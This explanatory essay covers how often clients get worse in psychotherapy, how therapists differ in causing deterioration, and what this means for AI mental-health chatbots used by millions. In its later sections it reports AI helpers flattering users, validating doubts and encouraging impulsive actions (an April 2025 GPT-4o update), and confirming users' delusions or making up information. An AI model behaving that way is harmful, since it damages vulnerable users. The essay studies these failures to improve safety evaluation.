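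Non-response, which usually means symptoms fell by less than half, is much more common than deterioration. *The effects of psychotherapies for depression on response, remission, reliable change*, a 2021 meta-analysis of 228 trials by Pim Cuijpers and colleagues, found that 59% of therapy clients had not responded after about two months. Most of these people were no worse than before, though some had lost time they could have spent on a better treatment.

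### What happens to people without therapy

Trials with control groups show how often similar people get worse without therapy. These are the pooled results for depression and PTSD:

| Problem | Control group | Got worse in therapy | Got worse in control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression in adults | Mixed | 5% | 12–13% |
| Depression in children and adolescents | Mixed | 6% | 13% |
| PTSD | Passive, such as a waiting list | 0.8% | 11% |
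| PTSD | Active, such as usual care | 0.5% | 5% |

The first row comes from the 2021 meta-analysis and the PTSD figures from Hoppen and colleagues. The second row comes from Cuijpers, Karyotaki and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of psychological treatments of depression in children and adolescents*, who pooled 40 trials with 3,779 participants. In every row, people in therapy were less likely to get worse. The difference for young people means that about 14 of them would have to receive therapy to prevent one case of deterioration. (The paper's abstract gives 5.1, which does not fit a difference of 7 percentage points.)

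An earlier meta-analysis by Cuijpers's group, *Negative effects of psychotherapies for adult depression* (2018), used only deterioration rates that the original researchers had reported. In its 18 trials, clients in therapy had a 61% lower risk of deterioration than people in the control groups (confidence interval 43% to 73%). The median deterioration rate in the therapy groups was 4%, but some trials had rates above 10%.

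These results make it very unlikely that established therapies do more harm than good on this measure. The trials can't rule out that therapy harms some people, because they measure only the net effect. Suppose that 130 of every 1,000 people get worse without therapy and 50 get worse with it. Therapy may have prevented 80 cases and caused none, or prevented 110 and caused 30, and the trial result would be the same. Metapsy tells clients that those who get worse in therapy would probably have done so anyway. That may be true of most of them, but the trials can't establish it.

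Researchers can also try to judge what caused each case of deterioration. Only one team did so in the trials that Hoppen and colleagues collected. It compared two group treatments for PTSD and attributed 73% of the deterioration in the trauma-focused groups to the treatment, against 33% in groups that discussed clients' current problems. The team measured symptoms at every session, so it counted temporary flare-ups that a comparison of first and last scores would miss. The harm did not seem to last. The accuracy of such judgements depends on the clinicians who make them, but they can identify harm to individual clients even when the average result is favourable.

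### How far to trust the trials

Few researchers report deterioration. According to the National Elf Service, which summarizes mental health research, 289 depression trials were otherwise eligible for the 2018 meta-analysis, but only 18 (6%) gave deterioration rates and were included. Those 18 trials had 1,655 participants, and only three met all four quality criteria. Hoppen and colleagues found harms reported in 36% of PTSD trials. If researchers are more willing to publish these figures when they are reassuring, the pooled rates for therapy will be too low.

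The larger meta-analyses of depression partly avoid this problem by estimating the missing rates. The method assumes that scores after treatment follow a bell curve, and uses a trial's reported mean and standard deviation to calculate how much of the curve lies beyond the threshold for deterioration. For response and remission, such estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with the rates researchers reported. But deterioration is less common than response and lies in the tail of the curve, where the assumption matters most. If a therapy helped most clients and badly harmed a few, the estimate would miss those few.

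McAleavey (2022), in *One in five, not one in 17, youth patients deteriorate during psychotherapy*, raises a different objection, that the usual threshold leaves out everyone whose score rose by a smaller amount, including some who really did get worse.

McAleavey estimates how many by working backwards from the published results for young people. In therapy, 54% improved reliably and 6% deteriorated reliably. If changes in scores follow a bell curve, only one curve fits both figures. Measured in units of the typical error in a change score, it has a mean of −2.23 and a standard deviation of 2.70. That spread combines real differences in change with measurement error. The two variances add up, and the error variance is 1 in these units, so the standard deviation of the real changes is:

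$$\sigma_{\text{true}} = \sqrt{2.70^2 - 1^2} \approx 2.5$$

On a curve with this smaller spread, 19% of clients are above zero, meaning their depression really got worse. The same calculation gives 36% for the control groups.

The criticism of the threshold is right, but the "one in five" estimate is uncertain. It assumes the same bell curve as the 6% figure it corrects, and it counts any worsening, however small. Depression also goes up and down from week to week, so some of these clients were probably having a bad week at the last measurement. The comparison with the control groups still favours therapy.

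If being on a waiting list itself makes people worse, comparing therapy with a waiting list could also make therapy look more protective than it is. This is somewhat less of a concern for the PTSD results, because therapy also did better than active control conditions, although that estimate is imprecise.

There is less evidence on treatment without a therapist in the room. Hoppen and colleagues found preliminary signs that group and technology-based treatments had higher rates of harm than individual face-to-face therapy, but they had few such trials. *Unguided bibliotherapy and digital self-help interventions based on cognitive behavioural therapy* compared a self-help book, a digital programme and a waiting list for socially anxious students. Three months later, the deterioration rate was 9.4 percentage points lower in the digital group than on the waiting list. The confidence interval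 runs from 2.4 points higher to 21.2 points lower, so the trial doesn't establish whether the programme prevented deterioration.

### Why base rates differ

*The Contribution of Therapist Effects to Patient Dropout and Deterioration* (Saxon, Barkham and colleagues, 2017) reports a reliable deterioration rate of 1.0% in its own British data. It also cites rates of 1.5% in British primary care and more than 6% in secondary care, and an average of 8.2% across a range of American clinics (Hansen, Lambert and Forman, 2002). Michael Lambert's summaries of the literature give a deterioration rate of 5% to 10%, a range other researchers often repeat.

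A large part of the difference comes from where researchers draw the line. Saxon and colleagues used the CORE-OM, a questionnaire of 34 items on well-being, symptoms, daily functioning and risk, with a score from 0 to 40. A change of 5 points counts as reliable. They calculated how many of the same 6,405 clients had deteriorated by six different definitions:

| Rise in score from start to end of therapy | Clients | Therapists with no such client |
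|---|---|---|
| Any rise | 6.2% | 13% |
| More than 1 point | 4.5% | 19% |
| More than 2 points | 3.0% | 28% |
| More than 3 points | 2.1% | 36% |
| More than 4 points | 1.5% | 42% |
| 5 points or more | 1.0% | 52% |

The strictest and loosest definitions of deterioration produce rates that differ by a factor of six. Trials of software have the same problem. In *Effects of a Self-Guided Transdiagnostic Smartphone App on Patient Empowerment*, 7.9% of app users had deteriorated after eight weeks by a clinically important rise in PHQ-9 score, and 27.6% by any rise. The control group's figures were 13% and 44.4%. A deterioration rate is therefore close to meaningless without its threshold, and so is a comparison between services that use different thresholds.

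The rate also depends on which clients researchers include. The 1.0% covers only people who completed therapy and filled in a final questionnaire. Another 3,554 clients in the study dropped out, and nobody knows their final scores. If 5% of them had reliably deteriorated, the rate for the two groups together would be about 2.5%. Saxon and colleagues cite research suggesting that clients who drop out tend to have poorer outcomes.

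Settings also differ. Specialist clinics see people with more severe and longer-lasting problems, and the American average covers several kinds of clinic, so the gap between 1.0% and 8.2% doesn't show how British and American therapists compare.

In a UK survey by Mike Crawford and colleagues, which Hoppen and colleagues cite, about 5% of people treated for common mental disorders said that therapy had done them lasting harm. This is several times the rate of reliable deterioration among British clients who completed primary care therapy, but both figures can be right, because someone can feel less depressed and still believe that a therapist damaged their marriage or their trust in professionals. A survey can find such people, whom symptom scores miss, but clients may blame therapy for a decline that would have happened anyway.

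### Therapies that may do harm

The averages for established therapies don't cover every treatment that therapists use. In *Psychological Treatments That Cause Harm*, Lilienfeld (2007) compiled a provisional list of potentially harmful therapies. A treatment qualified only if it had caused lasting harm to clients or other people and independent researchers had replicated the finding.

One example is crisis debriefing, in which counsellors encourage people to talk about a traumatic event soon after it happens. Scientific American's *Psychotherapy on Trial* reports that some studies found it increased the risk of PTSD. The article also names recovered-memory techniques, which are meant to uncover forgotten abuse but can produce false memories, and facilitated communication, in which a helper supports a disabled person's hand as they type.

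Therapists kept using these treatments despite the evidence against them, so clients could still receive harmful treatments that are screened out of comparative trials. In surveys from the 1990s, about a quarter of therapists with doctorates regularly used at least two recovered-memory techniques. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, one crisis-debriefing company in Atlanta sent therapists to 200 companies.

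Lilienfeld called the list "a work in progress", according to the British Psychological Society's *When therapy causes harm*. In *Potentially harmful therapies*, Williams, Botanov and colleagues later checked whether the original studies had reported their statistics correctly and had enough participants, whether significant results were suspiciously frequent for studies of that size, and whether the data supported harm more strongly than no effect or a benefit. They found evidence of harm from some of the treatments, but most of their measures were ambiguous.

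The list is therefore more useful as a set of warnings than as final judgments on each treatment. But it does show that a treatment can do harm even if it consists only of talking. Crisis debriefing is especially relevant to AI helpers, because encouraging someone to talk about a recent trauma looks like ordinary kindness, and a reader of the transcript might see nothing wrong with it.

### Whether some therapists have more clients who get worse

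Saxon and colleagues were the first to use a multilevel model to measure how much client deterioration varies between therapists. They started with a British database of 70,245 clients and 1,059 therapists, collected between 1999 and 2008. Because therapists might leave out their failures, the researchers kept only therapists who had recorded how therapy ended for more than 90% of their clients. They also required at least 30 clients per therapist. That left 85 therapists and 10,521 clients, of whom 6,405 had completed therapy and given scores at the start and end.

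Reliable deterioration was too rare for the model. It affected 67 clients, and 44 of the 85 therapists had no such client. The researchers therefore counted any rise of more than 1 point instead, which affected 287 clients. They argue that a lower threshold is reasonable because services should be alerted to possible harm sooner than to possible success. That makes sense for raising an alarm, but in a research result it means that many of the cases are small changes that could be noise.

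The researchers then adjusted for case mix. Unemployed clients had 2.7 times the odds of deteriorating, and clients who had recently thought of hurting themselves had about 1.5 times. Older clients were slightly more likely to get worse. So were clients who started with milder symptoms, probably because they had more room to get worse on the scale.

After these adjustments, the therapist effect was 10.1%, with an interval from 4.9% to 17.8%. In the model, 80 therapists were indistinguishable from average, and on average 4.6% of their clients deteriorated. One therapist was significantly better and had no clients deteriorate. Four were significantly worse, with deterioration rates of 11.8%, 12.1%, 14.1% and 14.9%.

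A client of one of these four was about three times as likely to get worse as a client of an average therapist. Part of that gap is probably bad luck, since the researchers picked out these therapists for their high rates. If all 85 had been equally good, ordinary 95% intervals would have marked about two of them as worse than average by chance. (The model pulls extreme estimates towards the average, so it should raise fewer false alarms than that.)

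The four therapists also had higher rates of reliable deterioration (1.5%, 3.5%, 3.1% and 3.0%) than the average group (1.1%). Saxon and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had identified the right therapists. This is only weak support, because the percentages would fit caseloads of 60 to 70 clients, and at that size each would represent one or two clients.

### Whether 10% is more than 5%

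Saxon and colleagues point out that their therapist effect is larger than the 5% to 8% that similar studies found for improvement. The data don't show that therapists matter about twice as much for harm as for benefit, partly because the two percentages come from different kinds of model.

Improvement is a number of points, so researchers can estimate the variance between clients from the data. Deterioration is a yes or a no. The model for it predicts the log-odds that a client will deteriorate, and each therapist shifts the log-odds up or down. On this scale the data provide no separate estimate of the variance between clients, so statisticians use a fixed value, π²/3 or about 3.29, which is the variance of a standard logistic curve:

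$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\text{therapist variance}}{\text{therapist variance} + 3.29}$$

An ICC of 10.1% then implies a therapist variance of about 0.37, or a standard deviation of 0.61 in log-odds. A difference of one standard deviation between therapists multiplies or divides a client's odds of deteriorating by 1.8. If 4.6% of an average therapist's clients deteriorate, about 8% do with a therapist one standard deviation worse and 2.6% with one a standard deviation better.

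The therapists' share of the variance in the yes-or-no outcomes themselves would be only about 2%, because whether a particular client gets worse is mostly unpredictable. Both percentages describe the same therapists. The logistic one is more comparable to the ICC for improvement, but only if deterioration is the lower end of a smooth distribution of changes, which safety researchers should not assume.

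The interval, 4.9% to 17.8%, matters more than this technical difference because it includes the whole range that earlier studies found for improvement. The study shows that therapists differ in how many of their clients get worse, but it can't show that they differ more in this than in how much their clients improve.

### Dropout and deterioration

Therapists differed more clearly in how many of their clients dropped out. Of all clients, 33.8% dropped out, more than half of them before the third session. Individual therapists' dropout rates ranged from 1.2% to 73.2%. Clients were more likely to drop out if they were unemployed, younger or non-white, or if they had been violent or had hurt themselves. Adjusted for such differences, the therapist effect was 12.6% (interval 9.1% to 17.4%). The 20 therapists whose dropout rates were significantly worse than average lost 49% of their clients,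 compared with 12% for the 13 whose rates were significantly better.

The size of this effect is also uncertain. Another study, which Saxon and colleagues cite, found a therapist effect on dropout of only 6.2%, although its average dropout rate was almost the same.

Saxon and colleagues found no sign that the therapists who lost many clients were also the ones whose remaining clients got worse. The correlation between therapists' rankings on the two measures was 0.07, and no therapist was significantly worse than average on both. The researchers suggest that the two kinds of failure may reflect different qualities in a therapist.

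That may be right, but the way the data were collected could also hide a connection between dropout and deterioration. Clients filled in the final questionnaire at their last planned session, so only those who stayed could count as deteriorated. If a therapist upsets people and the ones who are getting worse leave, they count towards the dropout rate but not the deterioration rate. A colleague who persuades the same people to stay will appear to have a higher deterioration rate. Deterioration rates for single therapists are also very noisy, which weakens any correlation. A service that measured only dropout or only deterioration would miss many of the therapists who do badly on the other measure.

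The therapists in the sample recorded over 90% of their therapy endings and may be more conscientious than others, so the study could understate how much therapists differ. The researchers also could not separate the effect of the therapist from that of the clinic, because there were only 14 sites, with few therapists at each.

### Counting harmful therapists

In *Therapist effectiveness* (2011), David Kraus and colleagues tried to estimate how many therapists are harmful. They studied 696 American therapists with ten clients each, assessing several areas of life and symptoms separately. They classed a therapist as harmful in an area if the therapist's average client had reliably worsened in it. The share of harmful therapists ranged from 3% for depression to 16% for violence and substance abuse.

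These figures are probably much too high. Kraus's team did not control for case mix, as Saxon and colleagues point out. With caseloads of ten and a therapist effect of 5%, only about a third of the variation between therapists' averages reflects real differences between them. Kraus's team also set the threshold for reliable change too low, because their formula left out a factor of √2. On the PHQ-9 figures used earlier, this would lower the threshold from 5.5 points to 3.9.

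The high shares for violence and substance abuse have another possible explanation. Depression scores tend to fall whatever the therapist does, but many of the same clients have no problem with violence or drugs when they start therapy, so their scores on those measures can rise much more than they can fall.

Kraus and colleagues also found that a therapist's results in one area hardly predicted their results in another. The highest correlation between two areas was 0.33. This suggests that therapists have specific strengths and weaknesses, so one overall score could hide a serious weakness. But noise again explains part of the low correlations. If a third of the variation in each ranking is real and the errors are unrelated, scores for even two identical abilities would correlate at only about 0.34. The errors probably were related, because the same ten clients supplied the scores in both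 areas, and that should have raised the correlations. So therapists' abilities probably do vary by problem, though less than the raw correlations suggest.

### Competence and the worst results

If some therapists do have more clients who get worse, a service would want to identify them before they treat anyone. Branson, Shafran and Myles (2015), in *Investigating the relationship between competence and patient outcome with CBT*, looked at whether skill ratings could do this. They followed 43 therapists who were training in CBT at the University of Reading while treating clients in England's public therapy service. Each trainee chose three session recordings, and experienced therapists scored each one from 0 to 72, with 36 as the pass mark.

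Trainees' ratings did not correlate significantly with their clients' average outcomes, either during the training year or in the six months after it. The share of clients who got worse fell from 5.5% to 3.3% after training, but by then the trainees had also gained a year of experience.

The researchers then compared the four trainees with the lowest ratings, the four with the highest and the 35 in between. Anxiety got reliably worse in 8 of the lowest-rated trainees' 120 clients (6.7%), compared with 3.1% of the middle group's clients and 2.4% of the highest-rated group's. If ratings had made no difference, the expected number among those 120 clients would have been about four.

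This pattern would be important if it held up, because it suggests that competence matters little above a certain minimum and a lot below it. But the evidence is only that four more clients got worse than expected. Chance alone would produce eight or more cases about one time in 20, and the researchers looked at 18 such figures in two tables. For depression, the lowest-rated trainees had five clients who got worse, where four were expected. One unlucky or unsuitable trainee could account for the whole difference.

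Branson and colleagues also defined deterioration loosely, as a rise of 3 points on either questionnaire, while the English service requires a rise of 6 on the PHQ-9. Their tables include 1,414 clients, but the text gives 1,247. They had no information about clients' backgrounds, so they could not adjust for case mix.

The study still illustrates why a weak correlation between therapists' skill and clients' outcomes doesn't rule out harm by a few therapists. Four trainees out of 43 have little influence on a correlation across the whole group, so it could be weak even if those four really did cause all the extra deterioration.

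## How a small average difference can hide a large difference in harm

Therapists can differ widely in how many of their clients get worse, even if they account for only about 5% of the variation in clients' outcomes. If we assume a bell curve, the figures behind the 5.8% therapist effect in the English service imply that a very good and a very poor therapist could differ more than tenfold in how often their clients deteriorate. This comparison is only an illustration, because nobody has measured deterioration at those extremes.

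### The end of a bell curve

In 2016, Saxon and colleagues reported that clients improved by an average of 7.85 points on the PHQ-9. The standard deviation was 1.455 points between therapists and 5.886 points between clients of the same therapist. By these figures, clients of a therapist two standard deviations above the mean improve by 10.8 points on average, 2.2 times as much as the 4.9 points for clients of a therapist two standard deviations below it.

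Suppose each therapist's clients spread around that therapist's average in a bell curve. The share who get worse by 6 points or more, the service's threshold for reliable deterioration, is then:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{-6 - \text{therapist's average improvement}}{5.886}\right)$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point. The result is 0.2% for the better therapist and 3.2% for the worse one, a 14-fold difference.

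| Therapist | Average improvement | Clients 6 or more points worse | Clients 10 or more points worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 SD above average | 10.8 points | 0.22% | 0.02% |
| 1 SD above | 9.3 points | 0.47% | 0.05% |
| Average | 7.8 points | 0.93% | 0.12% |
| 1 SD below | 6.4 points | 1.8% | 0.27% |
| 2 SD below | 4.9 points | 3.2% | 0.56% |

The ratio is so large because a bell curve thins out increasingly fast towards its ends. A client of the better therapist counts as deteriorated only if they fall at least 2.8 standard deviations below that therapist's average, compared with 1.9 for a client of the worse therapist. The ratio grows for more extreme harm, with a worsening of 10 points or more about 27 times as common among the worse therapist's clients.

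The 14-fold ratio amounts to only three more clients deteriorating in every hundred, though, and the therapists it compares are rare. Only about one in 44 is that far from the average in each direction. Between therapists one standard deviation above and below the average, the ratio is just under four.

The calculation also assumes that outcomes have the same spread among every therapist's clients and that each therapist has a single fixed level of success. It ignores the upper limit of the PHQ-9 and uses an average of 7.85 points, which is adjusted for case mix. With the raw average of 6.8, the two rates become 0.4% and 4.7%, a 12-fold difference.

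The raw figure implies that 1.7% of all clients should have deteriorated. About 1.8% did (1.1% of those who completed therapy and 3.4% of those who dropped out), so the bell curve describes the service's clients well as a group. It may still be wrong about individual therapists, who had about 66 clients each in the study and would typically have seen one deteriorate.

### A rare failure that barely moves the average

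In the bell-curve model, the therapists with the most clients who deteriorate also have the lowest average improvement, so a service with enough data could find them by comparing averages. Comparing averages doesn't work if the harm comes from a separate, rare failure.

Suppose that two helpers get identical results, except that 1 in 1,000 of one helper's clients ends up 3 standard deviations worse off than they would have been with the other. This lowers that helper's average result by 3 × 0.001 = 0.003 standard deviations. On the PHQ-9, with a standard deviation of 5, one person in 1,000 is 15 points worse off, but the average changes by only 0.015 points. A trial would need about 3.5 million participants to detect that difference.

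The spread of scores hardly changes either, because the failure raises the variance by less than 1%. If half of a study's clients saw each helper, the ICC would be about 0.0002%, which researchers would report as zero. Yet the flawed helper would seriously harm 1,000 of every million clients.

Small improvements for other users can hide such a failure in the average. If an update makes 999 users better off by 0.05 standard deviations and one user worse off by 3, the average still rises by 0.047, and the developer could report the update as an improvement.

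Looking at subgroups helps only if the researchers pick the right ones. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that even a subgroup's average effect compares two group means, so it can't show whether the treatment harmed particular people in the subgroup. The paper also separates harm a treatment causes directly from harm it causes through an intermediate step. For example, a chatbot might give someone good advice about their anxiety but still leave them worse off because they stay up until three every night talking to it.

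Checking whether the data follow a bell curve would not help much either. Saxon and colleagues plotted their data and judged that they could assume normality, but a failure affecting 1 client in 1,000 would have affected only about four people in their sample.

A failure rate near 1 in 1,000 is realistic for AI helpers. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) used a language model to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. The model classified about 1 in 1,300 (0.076%) as having severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. About 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, for instance in an acute crisis.

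These figures describe potential for harm, because the researchers saw only transcripts and don't know what happened to the users. They are also percentages of conversations rather than of users. If the failures were spread at random, someone who had 100 conversations would have a 7% chance of encountering at least one. More likely, the failures are concentrated among a smaller number of users who bring delusional beliefs to the conversation and are least able to disregard a bad reply.

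### What counts as the helper when it is an AI

In human therapy, it is obvious who the helper is. With AI, the helper could be the model that answers millions of people or the particular character that one person has been talking to for months. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues for something like the second view. He thinks we talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation thread, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware.

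Neither view lets researchers calculate an ICC for a single AI model. A lone model has no other helpers to differ from. If the conversation thread is the helper, every client has a helper of their own, and no statistical method can separate the helper's contribution from the client's. Researchers can only split the variation into the levels that take the therapist's place:

| Level | What changes | Closest human counterpart |
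|---|---|---|
| Model | The user talks to Gemini instead of Claude | A different therapist |
| Version | The developer updates a model, often under the same name | The same therapist after retraining |
| Instructions and persona | The app tells the model how to behave or which character to play | A treatment manual or a clinic's rules |
| Conversation | The helper responds to what it and the user have already written | A course of therapy with one client |
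| Repeated run | Chance gives a different reply to exactly the same text | None |

The last level exists because a language model calculates probabilities for the next piece of text and then picks partly at random. A researcher can see how much a model's replies vary by sending it the same message a hundred times, which can't be done with a therapy session.

*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models with 10 differently worded prompts asking for uses for a plastic bottle. Each combination of model and prompt was run 100 times. The choice of model explained 41% of the variance in how original the ideas were, the prompt explained 36%, and variation between runs accounted for 11%. The remaining 12% came from particular prompts suiting particular models. For the number of ideas, the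 model explained 51% of the variance, the prompt only 4%, and variation between runs 34%.

These percentages are far larger than any therapist effect, but comparing them would be misleading because the study measured properties of text and had no clients. In therapy research, most of the variance comes from clients' illnesses and lives, which would also reduce the share due to any AI model. The study is useful as a template, and it shows that how much a level matters depends on the outcome. For example, a prompt that makes a chatbot sound warmer might not change how often it misses a suicide risk.

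The shares also depend on which alternatives the researchers include. In *Stable Personas* (2026), models played characters with different degrees of ADHD. The assigned character explained about 90% of the variance in ratings of their symptoms, and the model explained less than 3%. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) found the opposite when simulated users wrote posts and commented on them. The persona explained 6% to 9% of the variance in comments per post. The model explained 10% when the simulation mixed two models and 32% when it mixed four, an increase that came mostly from one unusual model.

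The two results are compatible. If researchers assign characters that differ strongly in the trait they measure, the character will account for nearly all the variation. If they add one unusual model, the model's share will rise sharply. So "the model accounts for 5% of the variation" would mean little without a list of the models and instructions compared.

A change of version is easy to overlook because the name on the screen often stays the same. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a guide to auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, warns that systematic changes between versions look like random noise in data from a single period. An update can also change a chatbot more than a therapist usually changes between two appointments. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), an update to GPT-5 raised the share of acceptable replies in one test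 of difficult mental health conversations from 27% to 92%.

Repeated runs matter most for rare failures. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) ran each pairing of a chatbot and a simulated client three times and had another model score the risk. The ICC for a single run was 0.75, so about a quarter of the variance in risk lay between runs with the same set-up. Some of that variance came from the simulated client, whose wording also changed between runs. An ICC of 0.75 is good reliability for ranking chatbots, but a user has each conversation only once. If a chatbot gives a dangerous reply to a certain message once in 1,000 runs, a single test of that message will miss it 99.9% of the time.

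Even low rates can affect many people when a system has many users. OpenAI estimates that in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts this to 1.2 million people, based on 800 million weekly users. The figure doesn't imply that ChatGPT caused their suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI warns that because these conversations are rare, small changes in how it detects them can change the estimate a lot. If ChatGPT gave a dangerous reply to 1 in 1,000 of these 1.2 million people, that would be 1,200 people a week.

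### A million clients with one helper

Suppose a million people like those in the English service need help. In the first scenario, 10,000 therapists each see 100 of them. The bell-curve model implies that about 11,200 clients will get worse by 6 points or more. Good and bad therapists balance out, so the total will almost always be within about 250 of that number.

In the second scenario, all million people see the same helper, drawn at random from the same distribution as the therapists. The expected number of deteriorated clients is still 11,200, but it will be about 2,200 if the helper is two standard deviations better than average and about 31,600 if it is two standard deviations worse. There is an even chance that the number will be below 9,300, which would be slightly reassuring, but there is also about a one in nine chance that it will be above 20,000.

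For a client who doesn't yet know which helper they will get, the chance of deterioration is 1.1% in both scenarios. The spread still matters to society, because a bad draw would produce 20,000 more cases than expected at about the same time, and the median country, as Weilnhammer and colleagues note, has 13 mental-health workers per 100,000 people. It also matters to clients, because switching would not help them. Someone whose therapist does them no good can try another, who will probably be better, but here the other option would be the same helper.

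There are several AI helpers, of course, and spreading clients over them reduces the risk. How much depends on whether they fail independently. If the standard deviation of the total is SD₁ with one helper, then with *k* equally popular helpers whose deterioration rates have a correlation of *r*, it is:

$$SD_k = SD_1 \times \sqrt{\frac{1 + (k-1) \times r}{k}}$$

With one helper, the standard deviation is about 7,600 cases. With five independent helpers, it would fall to 3,400. If the five had a correlation of 0.5 with each other, it would fall only to 5,900, so most of the reduction would be lost.

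### Shared failures and shared repairs

Computer scientists call reliance on one algorithm, or on several with common parts, "algorithmic monoculture", after fields planted with a single crop. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed mathematically that it can lower the overall quality of decisions even when nothing goes wrong. If every employer switches to the same algorithm, their choices may be worse overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than each employer's old method, because they no longer correct for one another's errors.

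Many AI helpers are built on the same few models, and developers train different models on overlapping text. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani et al., 2022) tested whether sharing training data or an underlying model leads different systems to fail the same people. Sharing training data reliably did, while sharing a model had mixed effects that depended on how developers adapted it. The tests used standard datasets for studying algorithmic fairness, not conversations, so they are only indirect evidence about chatbots. Still, a person who asks a second chatbot whether the first was right can't assume its answer is an independent opinion.

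Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that the most common objection to it fails, at least in hiring. The objection is that if all firms use one algorithm, the people it rates poorly will never find work. But if there are 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job however many algorithms the firms use.

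This reply doesn't carry over to therapy, because the number of people who get hurt isn't fixed. One client's good outcome doesn't take a place from another, and a flaw in a shared helper can harm everyone it applies to. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if firms hired everyone above a certain score, people would have better chances with many algorithms than with one. They set this case aside for hiring because it assumes extra jobs, but it is the natural way to think about help.

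Two of their other arguments do apply to AI helpers, one against monoculture and one for it. The first is that if people always choose what looks best so far, a society that pools its information in one system is more likely to miss the best option than one with several independent systems, because an early run of bad luck can put everybody off that option. Likewise, if everyone uses one AI helper, nobody will find out that another would have harmed fewer people. The argument for monoculture is that faults are easier to find and remove when every result depends on one system.

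An update to ChatGPT in April 2025 shows both sides of this. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a new version of GPT-4o began to flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on a Friday. ChatGPT had 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday OpenAI had recognised the problem and changed the model's instructions, and on Monday it began to restore the old version, which took about 24 hours.

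A developer can change the behaviour of every copy of an AI helper overnight, so a mistake can spread or be corrected faster than in any profession of human therapists. Therapists have to be persuaded one at a time that a treatment such as crisis debriefing is harmful.

When one company controls a model, every fault can spread quickly, but only the faults that someone notices can be repaired quickly. Before OpenAI released an overly flattering update, its automated tests had looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway because the average ratings were positive. It found the problem within days because the flattery was widespread and easy to recognise. A failure that affected 1 vulnerable user in 1,000 would probably have lasted much longer.

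### Whether figures for therapists apply to AI systems

AI systems are not drawn from the population of English therapists, so the range of 2,200 to 31,600 in the example of the million clients is not a forecast for them. The average AI helper could be better or worse than the average therapist. The differences between AI systems could be smaller than those between therapists, because developers use similar data and copy one another's methods. They could also be larger, because all the therapists in the service had trained for the job and worked under supervision, and no such requirement keeps the worst companion apps off the market.

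The example is sensitive to this. The table keeps the average improvement and the spread between clients as they were and changes only the standard deviation between helpers:

| SD between helpers | Expected deteriorations per million clients | With a helper 2 SD above average | With a helper 2 SD below average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.73 points (half) | 9,800 | 4,700 | 17,600 |
| 1.46 points (as for therapists) | 11,200 | 2,200 | 31,600 |
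| 2.91 points (double) | 17,500 | 400 | 86,300 |

Even at half the spread, the worse helper has almost four times as many cases of harm as the better one. At double the spread, the expected number of cases also rises, because bad helpers add more cases than good ones can prevent.

Developers also test systems before release and hold back the bad ones, which should cut off the worst part of the distribution, but only for the problems they test for. In April 2025, none of the tests that OpenAI required a new version to pass measured flattery.

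The objection doesn't change the fact that all users of one AI system share its faults, whatever distribution AI systems come from. Having more users doesn't average those faults out.

### Whether wide benefit outweighs rare harm

Suppose an AI helper improves the average user's depression by half a standard deviation, or 2.5 points on the PHQ-9, which is about what therapy achieves in trials. Across a million users, that is a total gain of 2.5 million points. If the helper also makes 1,000 of them worse by 15 points each, the total loss is 15,000 points, so the gain is about 167 times as large as the loss. The two would be equal if the average benefit were only 0.015 points, which is too small for anyone to notice.

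Small benefits count when many people get them. This is a serious argument, and anyone who wants to ban a helper because of a few terrible cases has to answer it. Barkham, Saxon and colleagues (2025) make it for therapy in general in *Mapping the relation between trials methodology and practice-based evidence*. In their study, differences between therapists that were not significant in a trial became significant in the records of the whole service. They cite the psychologist Robert Abelson's two conditions for taking a small effect seriously: it must be clearly greater than zero, and it must be able to build up substantially. A rare harm can build up as easily as a small benefit, but a trial that compares averages will never show that the harm is clearly greater than zero.

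Adding up points also treats fifteen people getting one point worse as equal to one person getting fifteen points worse, though most people would consider the second more harmful. A one-point change on the PHQ-9 might reflect a week of slightly worse sleep, while fifteen points can take someone from mild symptoms to severe depression. The sum also leaves out the worst outcomes, because a client who dies has no final score.

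The people who benefit may also differ from those who bear the risk. *Technological folie à deux* (2025) suggests that many users could gain from low-level support, while the greatest danger is to those most vulnerable to mental illness. A patient who accepts the side effects of a cancer drug weighs their own benefit against their own risk, but a chatbot's developer may be trading a slightly better mood for most users against a psychotic episode for a few others, who don't know they are the ones at risk.

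The biggest weakness of the argument is that it compares the helper with having no helper, when the developer could usually offer the same helper with the fault repaired. If the repair doesn't make the helper worse for other users, the benefit they get from it is no reason to leave the fault in place, however large that benefit is. If the repair does make it worse for them, for example because a more cautious chatbot sends people to a crisis line when they only want to talk about a bad day, there is a trade-off, and developers should measure how much worse it gets.

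### People who would otherwise get no help

Many users of AI helpers don't have a therapist as an alternative. *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner* cites a World Health Organization survey in which 35.5% to 50.3% of people with serious mental disorders in high-income countries had received no treatment in the past year. Only about a third of people with major depression in these countries get formal mental health care, and 23% of those, or about 8% of everyone with major depression there, get care that meets minimum standards. A fair comparison therefore has to include the many people who get no treatment or poor treatment.

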